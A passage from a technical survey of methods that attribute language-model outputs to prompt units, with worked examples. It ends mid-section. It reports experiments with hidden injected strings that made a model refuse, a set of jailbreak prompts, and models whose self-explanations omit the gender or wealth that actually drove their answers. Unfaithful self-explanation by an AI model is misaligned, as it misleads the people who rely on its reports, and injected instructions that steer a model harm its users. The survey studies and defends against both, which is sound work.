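Later work moved from trees of phrases to lists of interacting units. Older methods for scoring interactions try every combination up to a given size, which limits them to about 20 units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reached about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It masks many different sets of units, chosen with a technique from error-correcting codes, and infers from the outputs which combinations had an effect. The result is a surrogate model with terms for groups of units as well as single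 ones. For "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies "never fails" as a double negative. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX predicted the model's output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than single-unit scores.

SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs for a text of 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination of units matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too, a pattern that decision trees learn well. They therefore fit trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and extracted the interactions from the trees. Their explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a surrogate that only adds up single-unit effects, and that surrogate stopped improving as the number of masks grew.

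Both studies used sentences as the units for a question-answering dataset. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Sentences interact just as words do, so moving to larger units does not make an additive explanation correct. Both papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

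Another method, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), links passages in different parts of the input by building a network of interacting tokens and grouping them into pairs of spans. In a fact-checking example, a pair might link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Explanations made of span pairs did better on most measures than those made of single tokens or token pairs. They also showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted text is removed, so the pairs that look most sensible to people may not be the ones the model relies on most.

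### When to add up scores and when to ablate the unit

Adding up token scores is exact if each token changes the output by the same amount regardless of the other tokens present. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and the ablation of whole sentences then all agree. Language models generally do not meet this condition, but weaker ones are enough for some methods. Leave-one-out scores add up to the effect of ablating the whole sentence if no two words within it interact. Shapley values add up to the sentence-level Shapley value if no interaction crosses a sentence boundary. An interaction between "Tokyo" and "Japanese" in the same sentence violates the leave-one-out condition but not the Shapley condition.

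The scale of the output can also create an interaction. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.50 without two words, and each word adds 2 to its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). One word raises the probability to 0.88 and both raise it to 0.98. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.20 in probability, although the joint effect is 0.48, so the words look partly redundant. In log-odds, the scores add up to exactly 4, which is the joint effect. Adding scores in log-odds is therefore safer than adding them in probabilities when the model is nearly certain. The two words in the "yen" example, however, remain strongly redundant even in log-odds.

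*DePass* and Integrated Gradients guarantee that all the scores add up to the output, but this isn't enough either, because it doesn't determine how the total is divided among sentences.

There is little reason to combine token scores when using a removal method. Leave-one-out can measure the effect of each sentence directly, and it takes far fewer runs with sentences than with tokens. Walker and Ewetz use block averages for gradient and attention methods but replace whole sentences when they perturb the text.

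Summing token scores from gradient methods can produce a shortlist of sentences to test. A claim that the model would have answered differently without a sentence still requires ablating the whole sentence. This test matters most for sentences with negations or conditions, and for those whose large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If two sentences state the same fact, an extra run is needed, because only removing both together shows how much the answer depends on that fact.

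## Tracing a response to sentences and passages of its prompt

Someone who asks a model about a long document often wants to know which passages the answer came from. Leave-one-out scores each sentence by removing it, which takes one model run per sentence. In a sample from TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences and the longest has 872. Newer methods need far fewer runs, and some need no extra runs.

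### ContextCite: random ablations and a linear surrogate

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score all the sentences of a prompt together. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the sentences. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying in the prompt.
2. Run the model on each shortened prompt and compute the probability p of the original response. The response stays fixed, so the model doesn't write a new one.
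3. Convert p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear formula better than probabilities do.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. Its weights are the scores.

The surrogate has the form

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. ContextCite finds the weights with LASSO, a type of regression that minimises

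(1/2n) · Σ (measured − predicted)² + λ · Σ |wⱼ|,

where n is the number of runs. The second term penalises every weight that isn't zero, so sentences with little influence usually get a score of exactly zero.

Suppose a user asks a model to pick one hotel from a list of sixty, and the prompt contains four sentences:

1. The Linden is the cheapest hotel on the list.
2. The Linden has a green roof.
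3. The Linden is next to the conference hall.
4. The Linden opened in 1931.

The model answers "The Linden". Eight runs give these invented results:

| Sentences left in the prompt | Probability of "The Linden" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.953 | 3.0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.354 | −0.6 |
| 1, 3 | 0.943 | 2.8 |
| 1, 4 | 0.231 | −1.2 |
| 2, 3 | 0.401 | −0.4 |
| 2, 4 | 0.012 | −4.4 |
| 3, 4 | 0.354 | −0.6 |
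| none | 0.015 | −4.2 |

These subsets were chosen to be balanced, so without the penalty, the weight of a sentence is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. For sentence 1, this is 1.0 − (−2.4) = 3.4. The other three weights are 0.2, 3.8 and −0.2. With λ = 0.1, LASSO moves each weight 0.4 towards zero, stopping at zero, which leaves scores of 3.0, 0, 3.4 and 0 and a constant b of −3.9. The explanation therefore keeps the price and the location and omits the roof and the opening year. The surrogate can also predict the log-odds for untested subsets. With sentence 3 alone, it predicts −3.9 + 3.4 = −0.5, or a probability of 0.38.

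An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are sentences. LASSO needs on the order of k · log(d) runs, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. In one example with 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response, 32 runs were enough. ContextCite can also explain a single statement within a response by measuring the probability of that statement given the prompt and the response so far, and it can reuse the same runs for every statement.

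### What ContextCite's scores predict

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained responses by two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents) and CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarise). They measured faithfulness in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the log probability of the response after removing the k highest-scoring sentences. In the hotel example, removing sentences 1 and 3 lowers the log probability by about 4.4 nats. For the linear datamodeling score, they took new random subsets of the sentences, added up the scores of the sentences in each subset, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities of the response.

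With 32 runs per response, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of ablations less well when the units were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. This favours sentences as units for a linear surrogate, but the word test used a different dataset, so the results aren't directly comparable.

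A high score means a sentence helped cause the response, but the sentence may not support the claims in the response. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence should get a high score. This makes the scores useful for finding errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answer followed from the context, and it was better at recognising wrong answers when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context.

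The scores can also point to unexpected causes. In one experiment, researchers hid a string of characters in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. For an article about a town in New York, ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise this article even without the hidden string. Across several types of attack, the injected text was the top-scoring source more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each.

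ContextCite misses some influences. If the model learned a fact in training, a prompt sentence that states the fact may get a low score because the model can produce the same response without it. Suppose a response reads "She was born in 1990. She is 34 years old." The model can calculate the age from its own first sentence, so the prompt sentence with the birth year may get no credit for the second. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by giving "he" a different person to refer to. Repetition also lowers scores. If five sentences state the same fact and any one is enough, each gets only a sixteenth of the effect of removing all five.

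A user can check for such problems by leaving a few runs out of the fit and testing whether the scores predict them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend this because a linear surrogate isn't always faithful. They estimate that an explanation takes about 32 times as much computation as the original response, though the runs can take place in parallel.

### MExGen: explanations from text output alone

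ContextCite needs the probability of the response, which many commercial services don't reveal. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that can work from text alone. It uses a scalarizer, a function that turns a text output into one number so that changes in the output can be measured.

When probabilities are available, MExGen's scalarizer is the average log probability of the tokens in the original response. Otherwise, the model writes a new response to each altered prompt, and the scalarizer measures how similar it is to the original. The scalarizer can compare embeddings of the two texts or use a model that judges whether one text logically follows from the other. It can also be BERTScore, which matches individual tokens by meaning, or BARTScore, which uses a second language model to calculate how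 probable the original response is given the new one.

Text scalarizers address the complaint that token scores are tied to one wording. If removing a unit of the prompt changes the response from "The bridge is closed" to "The bridge is shut", the similarity stays high, so the unit gets a low score. However, the explanation now depends on how a second model measures similarity. That model may give "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" a very high similarity score, although the difference matters a great deal to a patient.

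Besides leave-one-out, MExGen offers two algorithms whose number of runs also grows only in proportion to the number of units:

- L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by altering a unit only together with its close neighbours in the text.
- C-LIME fits a linear surrogate, like ContextCite, but alters only a few units at a time. The number of runs is a fixed multiple of the number of units, for example ten.

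C-LIME estimates a unit's effect when nearly all of the prompt is present, while ContextCite estimates its average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing. C-LIME stays closer to the prompt the user wrote, but ContextCite is better at detecting repeated information.

### From paragraphs to words

MExGen also needs fewer runs because it starts with large units and divides only the most influential ones. Suppose a prompt has 10 paragraphs, each with 5 sentences of 20 words, for a total of 1,000 words. The first pass scores the 10 paragraphs, the second scores the 10 sentences in the top two paragraphs, and the third scores the 40 words in the top two sentences. MExGen therefore scores 60 units instead of 1,000. Leave-one-out then needs 60 altered prompts instead of 1,000, and C-LIME, at ten runs per unit, needs 600 instead of 10,000. If the later passes also rescore the paragraphs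 and sentences that stayed whole, the total rises to 84 units, still less than a tenth of 1,000.

The saving depends on the first pass choosing the right paragraphs. Suppose paragraphs 3 and 8 both state a deadline, and the model's answer repeats it. The answer has a probability of 0.90 with both paragraphs, 0.89 with only one of them and 0.20 with neither. Leave-one-out therefore scores each at only 0.01. If paragraphs 1 and 5 affect the tone of the answer and score 0.05 and 0.04, the method divides those two instead, and all 40 words in the final explanation come from paragraphs unrelated to the deadline.

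L-SHAP helps here only if its neighbourhood is wide enough to include both paragraphs. C-LIME removes the two together only occasionally, so their scores stay low. Random subsets that leave out half of the paragraphs would give both higher scores. The average probability of the answer is 0.895 with paragraph 3 and 0.545 without it, so paragraph 3 scores 0.35, as does paragraph 8. With only 10 paragraphs, a first pass could use 32 random subsets before dividing any of them. But even this can miss a paragraph in which one sentence raises the probability of the answer and another lowers it by the same amount.

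### Tests of MExGen by computer and by people

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two summarisation datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about short paragraphs. They used three models, DistilBart (306 million parameters), Flan-T5-Large (770 million) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), all much smaller or older than current leading models. They could access Flan-UL2 only through an interface that returns text. They mainly compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software library.

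For each explanation, they removed the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The figures below are areas under the resulting curves, and higher is better. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
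| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that C-LIME consistently does best, but L-SHAP ties with it in one row and beats it in another. C-LIME's advantage over PartitionSHAP is large for DistilBart and small for the other two models. Leave-one-out comes within 10% of C-LIME with DistilBart and on SQuAD, so the extra runs add little there. With Flan-UL2, leave-one-out does worse than even PartitionSHAP.

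The choice of scalarizer also changed the scores. Explanations based on log probability scored well under every scalarizer used to evaluate them, so the researchers recommend log probability when it is available. Of the text-only options, BERTScore came closest to log probability.

They also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, who compared highlighted explanations of summaries from XSUM. The participants judged explanations based on BERTScore more faithful than those based on log probability, and C-LIME more faithful than L-SHAP. They had no significant preference between explanations made only of sentences and explanations that mixed sentences with phrases, which is weak support for the finer passes, at least for readers of short news summaries. The survey measured only how faithful the explanations looked, because the participants could not know what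 the model had relied on.

### A surrogate trained on prompts and responses

Both methods described so far query the model again for every new response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces ESCI, which trains a small network to explain a model's responses without querying the model. ESCI needs only example prompts and the model's responses to them.

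ESCI converts each sentence into a vector with an existing encoder. It then trains an energy function, a network that gives low values to matching prompt-response pairs and high values to mismatched ones. Some mismatched pairs combine a prompt with a response written by a person or another model, so the network learns the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, so the network learns which content belongs together.

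A second network, the interpreter, receives the prompt, the response and the response sentence to explain. For each prompt sentence, it produces a number mⱼ between 0 and 1 that represents how far to include the sentence in the explanation. Its training minimises

E(selected sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + λ · Σ mⱼ,

where E is the energy and the target is the response sentence. The interpreter thus learns to select sentences that fit the target and leave behind sentences that don't. The last term keeps the selection short. The whole system has about 181 million parameters and explains a response in one pass.

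Rezaee and colleagues applied ESCI to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini. They used HC3, a set of open-ended questions, and WikiBio, which they adapted so that the models wrote biographies from lists of facts. They also tested the energy function on 500 items to see whether it could distinguish a prompt sentence that led to a given statement from one that only shared its topic. It was correct 95.4% of the time after training on both kinds of mismatch, but only 57.2% after training on style alone. The language model Gemini-2.5-Flash generated the test items, so the result shows how well the function matches Gemini's selection of relevant sentences.

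To evaluate the interpreter, they checked whether its top sentence was among the top choices of other methods. In one comparison, they asked five language models which prompt sentences mattered for GPT-4o-mini's answers on HC3, and agreement with the interpreter ranged from 64% to 75%. On the Llama biographies, ESCI's first choice was among the top choices of sentence-level leave-one-out 58% of the time, but leave-one-out's first choice was among ESCI's top choices only 26% of the time.

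These agreement figures deserve caution. On the same biographies, a simple string matcher agreed with leave-one-out 100% of the time, while leave-one-out agreed with the string matcher only 13% of the time. The measure accepts every sentence that ties for one of the top two scores, which can make it very lenient. Agreement also doesn't establish influence, because two methods can choose the same sentence when it looks relevant but had no effect on the response.

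Rezaee and colleagues describe ESCI as observational rather than causal. It learns which prompt sentences tend to accompany which responses. If a prompt contains an obviously relevant sentence but the model answers from memory, ESCI has little basis for detecting that the sentence had no effect. ESCI also needs a surrogate trained separately for each target model, and a provider can change the model without notice, leaving the surrogate outdated.

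### Scores from attention with fitted head weights

People with access to a model's internals can also use attention weights. A plain average over all attention is unreliable, as the results for Phi-3-mini showed. But a transformer has many attention heads, separate units that each distribute attention in their own way, and some of them follow the relevant text much better than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit a weight for each head in a method called AT2. The score of a sentence s is

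score(s) = Σ θₕ · Aₕ(s), summed over all heads h in all layers,

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is the fitted weight of that head.

Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives sentence 1 attention of 0.30 and sentence 2 attention of 0.05, and the second gives them 0.02 and 0.40. The plain average ranks sentence 2 first, with 0.225 against 0.16. If the first head's attention predicts the effects of ablations well and the second's hardly at all, AT2 might learn weights of 5 and 0.1 for them. Sentence 1 then ranks first, with 1.50 against 0.29.

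AT2 learns the weights from ablations, much as ContextCite does, but it fits one set of weights for a model across many prompts. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 runs. After that, explaining a response takes less than half the time of a single run. Including training, AT2 uses less compute than a method that needs 32 runs per response once it has explained more than about 2,000 responses.

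Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. AT2 beat average attention and gradients, and performed about as well as surrogates that ContextCite fits separately to each response. Weights fitted on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as weights fitted on the task itself, and weights fitted on single tokens also worked for sentences. The researchers got similar results when they traced the final answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to sentences in its reasoning trace.

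On HotpotQA, discarding the passages with lower scores and having the model answer again improved its answers more than doing the same with scores from a surrogate fitted on 32 ablations. This is useful, but it doesn't prove that the scores are faithful, since removing irrelevant text can help a model whether or not it had relied on that text.

AT2 can't detect interactions between passages. It adds up attention from one run on the full prompt, which doesn't directly show when two passages are interchangeable. Attention also reflects evidence for all the likely next words, not only the one the model wrote. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model may attend to evidence for both, and AT2 may count the evidence for "dog" as a reason the model wrote "cat".

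### OmniTrace: attention without training

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needs no such training. It averages attention over all heads in the last third of the layers and adds up the attention from a response sentence's tokens to each unit of the prompt. A unit can be a text passage, an image, or a second of audio or video. OmniTrace records the attention while the model generates its response, so it needs no extra run. It marks a unit as evidence if the unit's score is at least 1.5 times the average score of the other units of the same type.

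The experiments covered three models that accept text, images, audio and video. For documents, the researchers used 400 questions, each with 15 text passages and images from a long document. They hid the two highest-scoring items behind blank placeholders of the same length and measured the fall in the log probability of the original response. From this they subtracted the fall after hiding two random items. A second test hid the top item for a single response sentence and compared the fall for that sentence with the average fall for the others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in nats per token:

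| Method | Extra runs per question | Whole response | One sentence against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 0 | 0.216 | 0.156 |
| Asking the model to cite | 1 | 0.184 | 0.317 |
| OmniTrace | 0 | 0.351 | 0.245 |
| OmniTrace with fitted head weights | 0 | 0.374 | 0.250 |
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 0.368 | 0.286 |
| ContextCite | 33 | 0.389 | 0.285 |

OmniTrace achieved 95% of the effect of leave-one-out on whole responses, without the 16 extra runs that leave-one-out requires. It was less successful at linking a particular sentence to its source, where asking the model for citations worked best. On audio, however, OmniTrace beat the model's own citations on both tests.

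The default version also suits some models better than others. Yan and colleagues chose its settings on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, its effect on whole responses to the document questions was only 0.105, and fitting the head weights raised this to 0.432. Anyone using OmniTrace on a new model should therefore run ablations first to check whether the plain average is good enough.

OmniTrace scores a unit by adding up the attention over all its tokens, so the score of two merged passages is exactly the sum of their separate scores. This is convenient when changing the granularity, but a long passage can score higher than a short one just because it has more tokens. The problem mainly affects documents with passages of unequal length, since seconds of audio or video within a clip take up similar amounts of input.

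## Attributing a response to concepts in the prompt

A single score for the sentence "The patient is 61 and smokes" doesn't separate the effect of the patient's age from the effect of smoking. Researchers separate such concepts either by scoring each content word in the prompt or by changing an attribute, such as age, everywhere in the text and comparing the model's answers.

### ConceptX: scoring the content words

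ConceptX, the method of Amara and colleagues, adapts an earlier token method. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, leave out different combinations of tokens, have the model answer each shortened prompt and measure how similar the answers are to the original one. They compare answers by the words they share, giving rarer words more weight. ConceptX scores only content words and compares answers by meaning:

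1. A grammatical parser and ConceptNet, a public database of words and their relations, pick out the content words. These are the concepts.
2. The user chooses a target text t. It can be the model's original response, a reference text such as a stereotyped answer, or a word for an aspect of interest, such as "harmful".
3. The software draws coalitions, which are sets of concepts that stay in the prompt. It always includes the coalitions that lack exactly one concept, and adds a random sample of others up to a limit.
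4. It deletes the absent concepts or replaces each with a neutral word or an antonym. The model then answers the altered prompt.
5. A sentence encoder E turns the answer and the target into vectors. The value of a coalition S is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts:

v(S) = cos( E(answer to S), E(t) )

The score of a concept is the average value of the coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that don't.

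Suppose a user writes "Recommend a gift for a nurse", and the target is the model's original response. The neutral replacements are "mention", "thing" and "person". Seven runs give these invented similarities:

| Prompt | Similarity to the original response |
|---|---|
| Recommend a gift for a nurse | 1.00 |
| Recommend a gift for a person | 0.70 |
| Recommend a thing for a nurse | 0.55 |
| Mention a gift for a nurse | 0.95 |
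| Recommend a thing for a person | 0.30 |
| Mention a gift for a person | 0.65 |
| Mention a thing for a nurse | 0.50 |

The four prompts with "gift" average 0.825 and the three without it average 0.45, so "gift" scores 0.375. "Nurse" scores 0.20 and "recommend" scores −0.06.

The negative score for "recommend" is misleading. In all three pairs of prompts that differ only in this word, "recommend" raises the similarity by 0.05. But the table includes "Recommend a thing for a person" without its counterpart, "Mention a thing for a person", and the low similarity of the included prompt pulls down the average for "recommend". If the counterpart were included and had a similarity of 0.25, the score would be 0.05. Small scores computed from few coalitions can therefore have the wrong sign. Both papers describe their scores as estimates of Shapley values, but a plain average over coalitions weights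 coalitions differently from the average over orders that defines Shapley values. If the budget covers only the coalitions that lack exactly one concept, the method ranks concepts exactly as leave-one-out does.

### Tests against TokenSHAP

Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini. To measure faithfulness, they drew samples of 1,000 short prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They kept only the highest-scoring words of each prompt and compared the new response with the original. ConceptX did about as well as TokenSHAP when the prompt kept up to half of its words, and better when it kept more. Amara and colleagues suggest that by this point ConceptX has restored every content word, while TokenSHAP has not.

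If they are right, the advantage comes from restoring content words before function words, and the test provides little evidence of how well ConceptX ranks the content words themselves. Comparing ConceptX with a random ranking of only the content words would settle this, but the test's random baseline ranks all tokens. The test also favours ConceptX when the target is the original response, because ConceptX's scores and the faithfulness measure both use embedding similarity. If the encoder doesn't capture a change in meaning, both can miss it. *llmSHAP* (2025) shares this limitation because it compares answers with the same small encoder, MiniLM.

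TokenSHAP is also a fairly weak baseline. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into Alpaca prompts and checked whether these words scored lower than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores should produce no gap, so noise alone produced a gap about half as large as TokenSHAP's.

To test whether ConceptX finds the cause of a biased answer, Amara and colleagues made GenderBias, a set of 240 prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases on all three models, and TokenSHAP did so in fewer than a tenth. However, ConceptX ranks only content words. This prompt has about four, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two half of the time. TokenSHAP ranks all eight words, which lowers the chance to a quarter. TokenSHAP still did worse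 than chance, perhaps because "CEO" influences a description of a CEO more than "woman" does.

The gender word ranked first nearly twice as often when the target was "woman" or "man" as when it was the original response. Part of this gain is automatic, because a response that mentions women is closer to the word "woman" than one that doesn't, whether or not it contains a stereotype.

### Steering a response by editing one word

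Amara and colleagues also used the scores to change text. They deleted the top-scoring word from sentences in film reviews and measured how far the probability of the original sentiment moved. Their headline result is a shift of 0.252, against 0.131 for random edits. The results by model are more mixed:

| Explained model | Random token | TokenSHAP | ConceptX with deletion | ConceptX with neutral words | Word chosen by GPT-4o mini |
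|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.417 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.417 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.133 | 0.348 | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.404 |

ConceptX beat TokenSHAP on two of the four models. Amara and colleagues think the other two depend more on words like "not" and "no", which a list of content words tends to omit. Asking GPT-4o mini which word was most responsible worked better than either method on all four models. But the test used a separate classifier, rather than the model being explained, to measure the shift in sentiment. It therefore shows whether the chosen word carries sentiment, but not whether the explained model relied on it.

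The safety test used 1,113 prompts written to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time. Deleting the word ConceptX ranked highest lowered this to 24.2%, compared with 31.2% for TokenSHAP's top word and 38.3% for a random one. Two simpler defences worked slightly better, namely deleting a word chosen by GPT-4o mini (23.3%) and adding a reminder to answer responsibly (22.3%). Deleting "steroids" from a question about steroids also changes the question, so a safe answer doesn't prove that the explanation found what made the model comply.

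Neutral replacements are meant to keep the prompt grammatical, but deletion did better in the safety test and on three of the four models in the sentiment test. This may be partly because some replacements are too close in meaning to the original word. GPT-4o mini, which chooses the replacements, is told to avoid synonyms, but the published examples include "common" for "usual" and "occurring" for "happening". A near-synonym barely changes the response, so the original word gets too low a score. ConceptX takes antonyms from ConceptNet and inserts a random word where ConceptNet has none.

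ConceptX's concepts are still single words, so it scores "heart" and "attack" separately. If a prompt gives a patient's age as 61 and later calls him retired, replacing either word leaves the other as a clue to his age.

### Estimating the effect of an attribute

Changing the patient's age everywhere in the prompt removes both clues. This produces a counterfactual text, the prompt as it would read if the patient were 35 and everything else were the same. The causal effect of the change is the difference between the model's outputs on the original and counterfactual texts.

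Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to write such texts. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had crowdworkers make the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. The effect of a change is

effect = f(changed text) − f(original text),

where f is the list of probabilities that a model gives to the ratings from one to five stars. Suppose "Excellent lobster" becomes "Terrible lobster" and the probability of four stars falls from 0.70 to 0.20. The effect on that rating is −0.50.

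Abraham and colleagues then tested whether established explanation methods could predict these effects. Most did no better than a simple baseline that used another review with the desired combination of opinions as the counterfactual.

Human editing is expensive, so *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) uses a language model instead, prompting it to change one concept and keep any concept that could confound the comparison. The paper also develops a more efficient alternative called matching, which searches existing texts for a close substitute, much like the baseline in *CEBaB*.

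### Comparing the effects with a model's own explanation

Measured effects can also be used to check a model's explanations of its own answers. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender.

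Matton and colleagues compute two numbers for each concept. The causal effect is the KL divergence of the model's answers to the changed question from its answers to the original, averaged over the possible changes. For gender in the nursing example, this is 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 nats. The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations, over the original and changed questions, that present the concept as a reason. For gender, this share is 0. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between the two effects across the question's concepts.

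GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, wrote the changed versions and judged which concepts an explanation cited. The researchers collected 50 responses to every version. Because 50 responses give only a rough estimate of the response distribution, they fitted one statistical model to all the questions together, assuming that concepts of the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size.

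They first used 30 questions from BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions that tests for social bias. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. Each cell below gives the causal effect, then the explanation-implied effect:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
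|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |

GPT-4o always cited the men's actions, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. The plain correlation of its six numbers is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they estimate the correlations for all questions jointly, which pulls the estimates for unusual questions towards the average.

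The direction of the changes is more informative than the score. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the two GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, the question was no less ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them more cautious, and their explanations omitted this. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich.

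Over all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. This ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). A model can also score high despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, and its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

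On 30 medical exam questions, where the researchers only removed concepts, the scores were lower: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question asks about long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with an eating disorder who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

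### Changing one concept without disturbing the others

All of these effects depend on the quality of the edits, and Matton and colleagues publish examples of several kinds of error:

- An edit can miss part of the concept. GPT-4o removed "man" from a description of a patient but left "he" and "his".
- An edit can change too much. When swapping the races of a Black man and a White woman, GPT-4o swapped their genders as well. When removing a patient's vital signs, it also deleted his body mass index.
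- The result can be incoherent. One edit removed the ultrasound finding of a mass, but the question still asked which cells "this adnexal mass" came from.
- Two concepts can overlap. GPT-4o listed a patient's symptoms and his reason for the visit as separate concepts, although both consisted of the same chest pain, sweating and nausea.

If an edit misses some pronouns, the concept's effect looks too small. If the edit also changes other things, the effect can look too small or too large. When concepts overlap, the redundancy problem recurs, and Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together.

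In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found a way to correct for unwanted changes that a rewriting model makes consistently. For example, GPT-4o tends to fix typos whatever it is asked to change. They studied reward models, which score responses and help train language models. One test measured how a film review's reward depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference. A review full of typos that started with a vowel got a reward of −7.6, and GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant, got −5.6. Comparing the two directly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, even though the rewrite also removed the typos.

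Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites:

effect = R(text rewritten twice) − R(text rewritten once),

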